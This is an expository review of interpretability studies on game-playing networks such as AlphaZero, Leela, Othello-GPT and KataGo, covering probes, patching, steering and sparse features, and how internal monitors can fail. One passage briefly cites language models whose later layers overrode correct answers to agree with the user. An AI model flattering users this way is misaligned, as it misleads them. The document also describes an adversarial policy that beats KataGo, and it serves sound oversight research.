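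The team also examined the worst 0.05% of errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions the probe predicted a higher score for White than Stockfish gave, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture in progress because its search follows exchanges further before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's evaluation would benefit from accounting for the next capture. This was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint that the team tried, so they didn't pick it for its result. However, the explanation was proposed after the fact and is based on only 12 of 30,000 test positions.

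The researchers repeated the probing on a second training run to check whether the concepts were stable across seeds, and found very similar results. Two runs aren't many, but this is encouraging for an overseer who wants to look for the same concepts in the next network. However, similar concepts did not lead to the same play. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs put 86% and 89% of the probability on one reply for Black, and the other two put 89% and 93% on another. Many strong players consider the two replies equally good. An overseer who found the same concepts in two such networks still couldn't tell which reply each would prefer.

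### Hex, Go and Stockfish

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite sides of the board. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style agent for nine patterns that Hex players learn. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces that the opponent can't separate because there are two ways to join them. They generated 2,500 boards for each pattern. The negative examples had the same number of pieces as the positive ones, but the pattern was broken up.

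As a more demanding control than random targets, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same fixed way and trained a second set of probes on the results. A scrambled board contains the same information but makes no sense as a game of Hex, so a probe that does equally well on it isn't relying on anything the network has learned. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity. Probes easily detected two edge patterns known as ladders, but with low selectivity, perhaps because an edge leaves few possible arrangements to tell apart.

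The layer where a concept was easiest to read depended on how soon the concept mattered. Probes did best in the last layers if completing the pattern would win the game, and in the middle layers if the pattern was useful only in the long term.

Lovering and colleagues also built positions that the agent would lose unless it used the pattern being tested. By the end of training, it could use all the connecting patterns to win. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result no matter who fills them. It still wasted moves in about a quarter of the dead-cell tests. Probes also detected dead cells less accurately, possibly because a wasted move doesn't matter once the game is decided. The agent's play in these tests began improving before the probe scores did, which suggests that the search found the patterns first and that training then built them into the network. The team did not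 test whether misreading a pattern on a board leads to a mistake on that board.

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected about 9,500 Go games with comments by volunteer reviewers. They used probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term. They tested one network that had learned by imitating recorded games and another that had learned by reinforcement learning, much like AlphaZero. The AUROC for "pincer", a form of attack near the corner, was 0.91 in both networks. For "ko", a repeating capture, it was 0.80 in the imitation network and 0.86 in the reinforcement-learning network, and for "eye", an enclosed empty space, only 0.67 and 0.73. On average, probes for the terms scored 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.96 and 0.98 for patterns defined by rules. The rule-based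 patterns were easiest to read in early layers and the terms in later ones.

Much of this gap comes from the labels. Reviewers often don't mention an eye that everyone can see, and they discuss moves that nobody played. The control word "opponents" isn't a Go term, but it scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "eye" in both networks, probably because reviewers tend to use it in certain kinds of position. A lie detector trained on people's comments could similarly end up detecting whatever prompts people to comment, rather than lies.

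Stockfish has since replaced its handwritten formula with a neural network. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) probed this network and found differences between the concepts it had learned and those in the formula.

### Concepts in Chess960

Most of these probes were tested on positions much like the ones they had trained on. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of changing the kind of position. They used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game starts. This makes memorised openings useless, but ideas such as controlling the centre still apply. Their network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but is much weaker at Chess960.

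The team chose six strategic concepts. For standard chess they drew on an existing collection of 1,500 expert-labelled positions. For Chess960, strong players labelled 240 new positions, 40 for each concept. The network reads a position and a candidate move as a sequence of 79 symbols, or tokens, and computes an activation for each token at each layer. The team fitted three kinds of probe at four of the network's 18 layers:

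- The concept vector uses one token's activation and looks for a sparse direction along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it.
- Logistic regression uses the same activation, but must also find a cut-off between "yes" and "no".
- The third probe is a small neural network that sees the activations of all 79 tokens.

The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of probes trained on standard chess. The first number in each pair is for standard chess and the second is for Chess960.

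| Concept | Concept vector | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 → 76.5 | 77.0 → 72.5 | 63.4 → 56.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 → 75.8 | 77.2 → 70.4 | 65.3 → 59.2 |
| Centre control | 77.2 → 72.9 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 57.2 → 51.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 → 72.4 | 79.6 → 67.9 | 62.3 → 53.1 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 → 71.3 | 72.9 → 63.3 | 59.8 → 53.4 |
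| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 → 74.6 | 81.8 → 72.6 | 66.8 → 56.7 |

In Lomasov and colleagues' figures, accuracy fell in all 18 comparisons, by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points and by 7.6 on average. They describe the drop as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns, but only four of the falls reach 10 points. As a proportion of the original accuracy, the falls range from 2% to 15%. Some of the loss is probably real, since accuracy fell every time, but the comparisons share the same network and positions, and 40 examples per concept is very few. If a probe recognises 70% of 40 positions, the standard error of that figure is about 7 points, nearly as large as the average fall.

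Memorisation probably does not explain the loss either. If the probes had learned patterns found only in standard chess, training them on Chess960 should have improved their accuracy there. When the team did this, the concept vector's accuracy on Chess960 rose by at most 2 points for three of the concepts and fell by 2 to 7 points for the others. The network may represent these concepts less clearly in Chess960, or the new positions may be harder to classify. Forty examples may also be too few to train a probe; McGrath and colleagues used at least 50,000 positions for each of theirs.

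### Whether late layers lose human concepts

Probes in the Chess960 study were most accurate in the early layers, at around 70–85%, and fell to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards "alien" representations, and describe a network that becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. However, they compared layers of a single network, which are successive steps in the same calculation, not players of increasing strength. McGrath and colleagues did follow a network through training, and found that threats and material became harder to read from AlphaZero's late layers as it grew stronger, which gives the claim some support.

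McGrath's explanations for fading concepts fit the Chess960 results at least as well. A network choosing a move doesn't need to keep a record of the open files once it has worked out how they affect each move. The choice of concepts also matters, because all six concern strategy. In the Hex agent, long-term concepts were easiest to read in the middle layers and immediate ones at the end. In AlphaZero, the score for a mate threat rose through all the layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) found that the chess network Maia-3 relies more on its deeper layers for knight forks when its skill setting is higher. Maia-3 learned to imitate people, so it might be expected to use human ideas, but the result does show that deep layers can process them.

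The probes may be too weak to distinguish between these explanations. The small neural network receives the same input as logistic regression, plus 78 other tokens, so with suitable weights it could give the same answers. Yet on standard chess it scored 12 to 17 points lower on every concept. The problem must therefore lie in how the probe learned, perhaps because of the penalty or the shortage of examples. Low scores in layer 15 could have the same cause.

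The high scores in early layers are also hard to interpret, because Lomasov and colleagues report no results for the raw input, an untrained network or random targets. Two of their six concepts are about advancing particular pawns, and the network's input includes the candidate move. A probe on an early layer could just be detecting which piece is about to move. If so, the decline with depth would be weak evidence about strategic understanding.

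### What a readable concept proves

If a probe passes its controls, information that predicts the concept is easy to extract from the network, at least for inputs like those in the test. This is a substantial result for AlphaZero, which learned without human games. But the probe may rely on a confounder instead of the concept, as a probe for basketballs might rely on the colour orange. McGrath and colleagues point out that testing on new positions doesn't rule this out, because the confounder may accompany the concept there too.

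The usual remedy is to change the concept and see what happens, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen stands between its own king and an enemy rook, moving the queen so that it can't be captured also puts the king in check. Researchers can change the activation instead, but this may produce one unlike any the network normally computes.

There is also no probe score at which a concept definitely counts as present. An r² of 0.75 for Stockfish's total score might mean that AlphaZero's network computes something similar but less accurate, or that the probe misses part of what the network represents. It might also mean that AlphaZero and Stockfish evaluate some positions differently, as the 12 captures of the queen suggest.

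The concepts that are easiest to read are not necessarily the most important. Pálsson and Björnsson compared several kinds of probe on a world-class chess engine because other researchers had questioned the method's reliability. Pálsson's thesis on explaining game-playing programs, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta* (2024), reports that probing results were only moderately correlated with the importance of concepts. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to detect information, compare layers and suggest hypotheses to test by intervention, but advise against judging a system's safety from probe results alone.

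Probes also can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for. Most of the probe scores for AlphaZero levelled off halfway through the network, and McGrath and colleagues infer that the concepts they tested mainly cover the earlier layers. Later layers may be involved in selecting moves or computing things the team didn't test for. When the team searched for patterns without labels, they couldn't explain most of what they found in those layers.

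## Interventions and stress tests: whether a represented concept decides the move

A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Researchers can test this by changing the activation partway through a calculation and letting the remaining layers finish. If the output changes as expected for that concept, the edited numbers must influence the output.

### Patching and steering

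Activation patching copies part of an activation from one run of a network into another. Suppose a chess network prefers a winning rook move that would stop winning if one black pawn stood a square further forward. Researchers run the network on both positions and save the activations. They then rerun it on the original position, but at one layer they replace the activations for a single square with those from the altered position. If the preference for the rook move drops sharply, the replaced activations contained information the network needed. Repeating this for every square and layer shows where that information is at each stage of the calculation.

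Researchers often measure the effect of patching in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct move. A probability of 50% corresponds to log odds of 0. If patching lowers the log odds from 0 to −1.88, the odds become e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.15 to 1, a probability of about 13%.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, as in the earlier example of a threat to the king. Schut and colleagues, for instance, amplified concept vectors in AlphaZero. Researchers can use steering to test a claim about what a direction means, whereas patching mainly locates information.

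Either kind of edit can put the network into a state that no real input produces. The later layers were not trained on such states, so the move may change because the edit disrupted the calculation, regardless of what the direction represents. Patching is somewhat safer because the copied numbers come from a real run, but they may still conflict with the numbers around them. Researchers therefore compare their edits with random ones of the same size, and check that the output changes in the specific way they would expect if the network used the concept. An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may hold the same information.

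### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested whether a network trained only on lists of Othello moves learns to represent the board. In Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Their network, Othello-GPT, is a small language model whose vocabulary consists of the 60 squares on which players can place a disc. The team trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves and gave it no information about the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the team removed all training games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

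A flexible probe read the contents of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%. To test whether the network used this information, the team chose a disc and adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified the disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. Measured against the edited board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

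The team repeated this with 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This result is more convincing because no game in the training data could have led to such a board. The network must have been applying something like the rules of Othello to the board represented in its activations.

When the team flipped a disc at only one layer, the next layer could restore the original colour, because the activations for earlier moves still contained the true history. The team had to repeat the edit at five successive layers. If an overseer corrects a concept at only one layer of a language model, later layers may undo the correction in the same way.

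Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, so Li's team concluded that the representation was nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that linear probes work when they classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. A legal move traps the other player's discs between the mover's own, whichever colour is moving, so a network that labels discs this way can use one calculation for both players.

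Suppose the value along a direction is +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then has the value +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so no cut-off along that direction separates black from white. A flexible probe can still recover the colour by combining the value with whose turn it is. Some of the network's components switch between Black's and White's moves from turn to turn, as we would expect if the network sorts moves into "mine" and "yours".

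By describing discs as "mine or yours", Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer. They measured 0.10 errors after the edit and 2.72 without it. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left only 0.02 errors. But Li's edits, which used black and white, had worked almost as well, so the success of an intervention didn't settle which description was right. "Mine or yours" is better because it is simpler and explains why the linear probes failed.

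Even this description is incomplete. From about the middle of the game, the correct list of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board may be enough. Yet editing the represented board late in the game changed the predictions, leaving only 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task.

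Other networks also learn to represent the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy. But predicting legal moves is an unusually favourable case, because the board and the player to move completely determine which moves are legal. To choose a good move, a network must weigh many concepts against one another.

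### Look-ahead in Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether Leela's network, when it plays without search, considers future moves or instead relies on patterns in the current position, such as the shape of a knight fork. They used puzzles with one winning line. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

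The researchers needed an altered position for each puzzle to use in patching, so they generated many small changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker version of Leela. This made it more likely that the difference involved calculation the weaker network couldn't do.

They then patched one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, excluding the square where the first move lands and the altered square, which matter for obvious reasons. This comparison is strict because it compares one square chosen in advance with whichever of 61 others had the largest effect.

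Leela is a transformer, in which attention heads move information between squares. For each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, a head computes a number that sets how much information flows from one to the other. One head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the number for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. Because the first edit changes only one number, general disruption is unlikely to explain the drop.

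Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Stopping the heads for the third move's piece from carrying information away from that move's landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

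The selection of puzzles limits these results. The team began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and the weaker version didn't. Excluding Leela's failures was reasonable, because nobody knows which line to look for when it fails, but it means the experiment doesn't show what happens to look-ahead when the network plays the wrong move. Most of the remaining puzzles begin with a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. The researchers followed only one line of play, so they didn't show that the network compares alternatives, as a search algorithm does.

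They also didn't identify the whole mechanism. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) studied the same network and found additional heads involved in look-ahead. A mechanism also may not stay in the same layers. Maia-3 relies more on deeper layers for knight forks when its skill setting is higher. Litman measured a shift of 0.88 layers out of eight between settings 700 and 2500, with the same weights. A monitor that watches one layer might therefore become less reliable when a user changes a setting.

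### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse, where one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Unlike AlphaZero, it had no built-in search or model of what each move would do. It ran its three layers three times before every move.

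The researchers used two concepts for each square. One is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never". Both labels depend on the network's later moves, so a probe that predicts them is detecting something like a plan. Linear probes predicted the labels much better from the network's activations than from the raw board. When the team made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions improved with each extra pass through the network, which suggests that the network was refining the plan.

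To test whether the plan guides the moves, the team built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the "never" direction to squares along the short route and, at the start of the long route, added the direction for taking it. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, the edits succeeded in 90–99% of levels when redirecting the player and in 56–81% when redirecting a box.

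Random vectors of similar size also succeeded surprisingly often, in 28–34% of the levels for the player's route and 4–32% of those for a box. The results varied greatly from one random vector to another. Perhaps some disrupted the plan for the short route, leaving the long one as the obvious alternative. The probe's directions still did far better, but a success rate of 90% is less impressive when random vectors can reach about 30%. The 200 levels of each type were also rotations and reflections of only 25 originals.

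In many positions the plan seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the same pattern by examining the weights of a Sokoban network. Certain entries of the activation store future moves, and the weights that connect them encode how each move changes a position on the grid. These weights extend a path square by square from both ends. When a path reaches an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it. This is stronger evidence than a probe or an edit alone because it explains how the network produces the plan, though Taufeeque and colleagues describe their account as partial.

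### Forgotten puzzles

Jenner's team studied only puzzles that Leela solved. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines what happens in the same network when it fails. To see what the network would play if it stopped early, the researchers used the logit lens, which here meant switching off every layer after a chosen one and feeding the result to the policy head. The policy head had been trained only on the last layer's output, so these readings might have been meaningless. But when the researchers played the shortened networks against one another, their ratings rose from 351 with no layers to 1,670 with only the last layer missing. The full network reached 2,268.

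In many puzzles, the network chose the winning move when cut off at some middle layer, but chose a different move when run in full. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner's criteria for difficult positions, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the full network solved. To exclude lucky guesses, they required the full network to favour the player's later winning moves once the earlier ones had been played. Forgotten puzzles are less common in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the reported results imply about 450.

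To test whether a failure of look-ahead explained the forgotten puzzles, the researchers repeated Jenner's experiments on them. All three kinds of evidence for look-ahead were still there. The third move's landing square had an unusually large effect. Blocking the same number in the same attention head lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The effects were somewhat smaller than before, but the network was clearly still calculating the winning line. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move remained the network's top choice until the last step of the last layer.

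In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value head also gave the position after the correct move a higher chance of winning than the position after the move the network chose. The researchers had to feed both resulting positions into the network to get these evaluations, so the network doesn't necessarily have these evaluations available when it chooses a move. The result does show that the network can recognise the better position once it is on the board.

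The training objective doesn't explain the failure either. The policy head learns from the search's visits, and when the researchers ran the training search on these positions, an average of 93.1% of visits went to the correct move. If these positions had occurred in training, they would have pushed the network towards the solution.

The researchers suspected that the network preferred safe play. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. To measure the preference at each layer, they used concepts from Stockfish's old formula, such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much each legal move would change a concept, then averaged the changes, weighting each by the probability the layer gave that move. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that reduces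 it by 20, its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers increasingly favoured safe ones.

They then steered the network against this preference, using a direction calculated from ordinary games so that the puzzles had no influence on it. The best intervention, which reduced the emphasis on limiting the opponent's threats just before the last layer, recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the general set, the steered network solved 519 puzzles that the original network had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved.

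This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it may not be the whole explanation. The edit was large, about half the typical length of the activation, although random directions under the same procedure did much worse. More importantly, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that the network hadn't solved at any layer. These had no visible solution to restore, so the edit must do more than stop the network from discarding solutions it had found. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a network that plays more aggressively will solve more of them for that reason alone. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks but did the causal experiments on only one network.

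A correct internal concept therefore need not determine what a network does. Someone who read the winning line from Leela's middle layers would predict the wrong move in every one of these puzzles. Similarly, a company that finds the right answer in a language model's activations could still get a different answer from the model. The researchers cite studies in which language models' middle layers contained correct answers that later layers replaced, either because the prompt included false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model is unable to find the right one, so an overseer can't rule out a dangerous capability from wrong answers alone.

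With enough search, the full engine finds the winning moves in forgotten puzzles, probably because the search uses the value head as well as the policy head, and the value head is usually right in these positions. The last layer slows the search here by giving the correct move a low initial probability, but it helps on solved puzzles, so removing it would be a poor fix.

### Sparse features in Leela

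Unlike the experiments so far, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026) decomposes the newer Leela network BT4 into features without researchers choosing any concepts beforehand. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. The researchers trained a sparse substitute for each part. The substitutes resemble sparse autoencoders, but they learn to reproduce what a part computes rather than a single activation.

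Three chess players rated each feature and neuron from 1 to 5 on how consistently it responded to one recognisable thing. Features from the feed-forward parts averaged 4.15, features from the attention parts 3.73, and single neurons 2.05. The decomposition produces units that people find easier to interpret than single neurons. But three raters is a very small sample, and a feature can look consistent where it is most active yet fail to respond to other instances of the concept.

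The researchers also wrote rules for some of the features and compared each rule with its feature on real positions. Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of cases fitting the rule in which the feature is active. The table gives some of their results in per cent.

| What the feature appears to detect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100 | 100 |
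| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| A square where the player's queen or rook could give checkmate | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| A threat of immediate checkmate by the opposing queen | 67.0 | 10.0 |
| A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5 | 11.6 |
| The square the chosen piece will leave | 88.0 | 1.7 |

Simple features have high precision and recall, but many of the others have fairly high precision and low recall. If an overseer used the feature for checkmate threats by the queen as an alarm, it would detect 100 of every 1,000 real threats and raise about 49 false alarms. There is probably a threat when the alarm sounds, but its silence lowers the chance of a threat by only about a tenth. An overseer usually wants to know that something dangerous is absent, which a feature with low recall can't establish.

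The researchers attribute low recall partly to feature splitting, where the network divides a human concept into several narrower ones. For example, one feature might respond to threats along a diagonal and another to threats along a file. The network may then detect every threat even though the rule is too broad for any single feature to match. This is a reasonable defence of the features, but it doesn't help the overseer much, because they would have to find all the narrower features and show that none was missing. The researchers also ignored activations below 10% of a feature's maximum, which may have lowered recall further.

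The researchers used the features to trace how BT4 chooses a move. In one position, White can give checkmate with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Switching off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%, and removing the pawn itself raised it to 91.7%. The close agreement suggests that the feature represents the pawn accurately. The researchers followed the effects through later layers and concluded that the network gave too much weight to defending its own pieces, which resembles the preference for safety in forgotten puzzles.

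Other edits in the same position are harder to interpret. Three features transfer information about a bishop that supports the queen. Blocking that transfer only reduced the probability of checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%. A stronger edit, which subtracted twice each feature's contribution, reduced it to 0.7%. But subtracting twice the contribution reverses the normal signal instead of just removing it, and the reversed signal may never occur in a real game.

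Another difficulty is that the most influential features differ greatly from move to move. On average, the 100 features that most influenced the network's top move overlapped by only 7% with the 100 that most influenced its second choice. An overseer who traces the reasons for one move therefore learns little about the reasons for the other.

### A blind spot in Go

A concept can also work in almost every position and fail in a rare kind that ordinary tests don't include. Unfamiliar positions lowered probe accuracy by a few percentage points in the Chess960 study, but in Go they can make a superhuman program lose. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Strong Go programs are normally excellent at judging whether a group is in danger, but they often misjudge a cyclic group, which forms a closed ring.

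*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attack could succeed even when KataGo made ten million search visits per move. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

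Search corrects Leela's mistakes in forgotten puzzles but doesn't reliably correct KataGo's here. A likely reason is that search depends on the network's evaluations. When the policy head gives a good move too low a probability, search can correct the mistake if the value head evaluates the resulting position accurately. If that evaluation is also wrong, searching further mostly repeats the error.

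KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. The researchers trained an earlier attacker further, and it won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. The developer added positions from this attack too. The researchers then trained another attacker, which built larger rings and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits per move. Both win rates were lower than the original attack's against an undefended KataGo, so the defences had by then made the failure harder to exploit but had not removed it.

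On ordinary games, a probe for "this group is safe" could have passed every test, and editing the concept could have changed the moves as expected. The failure appeared only when someone trained an opponent to look for it. Human judgement wouldn't have helped much in finding it, because people find these positions easy to play correctly.

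## Teaching experiments: new concepts from AlphaZero to other networks and to grandmasters

People easily judge the cyclic groups that KataGo gets wrong. A superhuman program may also rely on ideas that people don't have. The best-known candidate is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. Probes can't reveal such ideas. McGrath and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations without using labels, and they could interpret some of the patterns but few in the later layers.

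Schut, Tomašev and colleagues also searched AlphaZero for concepts without using labels, but they tested the concepts by teaching them, first to weaker versions of AlphaZero and then to four chess grandmasters. They posted the study as a preprint in 2023 and revised it for a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's search

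The researchers first pair the line of play that AlphaZero's tree search chose with a worse line from the same search, which AlphaZero either valued clearly lower or visited less often. They assume that some concept explains the preference. The chosen line might increase the concept, as when a plan makes the pieces more active, or keep it low, as when a plan avoids losing a piece.

Let z_t⁺ be the activation at some layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z_t⁻ the activation after t moves of the worse one. To find a concept that the chosen line increases, the team looks for the vector v that solves

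minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every t ≤ T

Here T is 5 or 10, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising this sum drives most entries to zero, which fits the team's requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. If the chosen line keeps a concept low, the team reverses the inequality. As printed, the problem has a useless solution, v = 0, which satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. A working version needs an extra condition, such as requiring the left side to exceed the right by at least 1.

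Suppose an activation has only two numbers. After one move, the chosen line gives (3, 1.5) and the worse line gives (2, 1). After two moves, they give (4, 1) and (2, 2). The first number is higher in the chosen line after both moves, while the second is higher once and lower once. With a required gap of 1, the solution is v = (1, 0), which gives the second number zero weight.

A single pair of lines would leave too many possible vectors, so the team adds constraints from worse lines that branch off later in the chosen line. But if all the constraints come from one starting position, as in the printed formula, there are still only a few dozen inequalities for 16,384 unknowns. The data then don't identify the vector, because many fit equally well, and the preference for few non-zero entries determines which one is selected.

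To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late, the team had it play 1,308 games against itself. They kept 3,974 positions in which the final network and a version rated 75 points lower preferred different moves.

### Checks on familiar concepts

Nobody has labels for the new concepts, so the researchers first tried the optimisation on concepts people already know. They measured how often the inequality held on new examples, where guessing would give about 50%. In layer 19, it held in 99% of cases for the presence of a particular type of piece, 92% for strategic themes such as knight outposts, and 76% for concepts from Stockfish's formula. Ten training positions were often enough for the piece concepts. The Stockfish average includes some strange results, such as one version of White's king safety that scored 0% in layer 19 and 100% in the three other layers tested.

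The team also tested whether the vectors affect AlphaZero's moves. They amplified a concept by replacing the activation z with

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, α is between 0 and 1 and sets the size of the edit, and β scales the added vector. Each strategic theme came with 100 puzzles and a list of correct moves. Amplifying a theme's vector could increase the number of puzzles the network solved, and the vectors that had done best in the previous check produced the largest improvements.

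However, the edit also shortens the original activation. The best value of β was 0.01. With that value, if α is 0.1 and the activation has length 100, the formula shortens the activation to 90 and adds a concept vector of length 0.1. Nearly all of the change is the shortening, which has nothing to do with the concept. The shortening probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since better vectors helped more, but a run with the shortening alone would have shown how much it contributed. Adding much more of the vector did harm. In layer 23, the network solved 59% of the puzzles used for tuning when β was 0.01 and 40% when β was 2. The experiment also covered only the familiar themes, so it provides no evidence that AlphaZero uses the new concepts to choose its moves.

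### Teaching a weaker network

Many of the vectors the search finds apply to only one position or repeat known ideas. To select useful ones, the team tried to teach each concept to a student network. They collected prototypes, which are positions where the concept's vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a worse one at every step. The student for each concept was an earlier version of AlphaZero, the latest one that agreed with the final network's preferred move on fewer than 20% of that concept's prototypes.

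They then trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, and counted how often the two networks preferred the same move on the rest. Students trained on a concept's prototypes agreed with the final network more often than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the prototype-trained students reached a level that takes 10,000 to 250,000 training steps by self-play.

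This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Both versions of the study attribute this to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so the figure mostly reflects how few concepts met that rule. It doesn't measure how many concepts students failed to learn or how hard concepts are to learn.

The students trained on prototypes improved more than those trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. Prototypes seem to be good training material in general, so part of the gain may have little to do with the particular concept. The students also learned from moves rather than from the vector itself, so a student could learn to choose the same moves without forming the same direction in its activations. Because each student was an earlier version of its teacher, the experiment doesn't show that a concept would transfer to a separately trained network.

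### Whether the concepts are new

People may already know a concept that an earlier version of AlphaZero lacked. The researchers therefore ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, along with positions from grandmaster games, through AlphaZero's network and compared the ranks of the two sets of activations. The rank of a set is the smallest number of directions that can be combined to produce every activation in it.

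| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

In layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games have a rank 412 higher than those from the human games, a difference of about 5%. They must therefore vary in at least 412 independent directions in which the human games' activations don't. The human games may also have directions of their own, but comparing ranks can't show whether they do.

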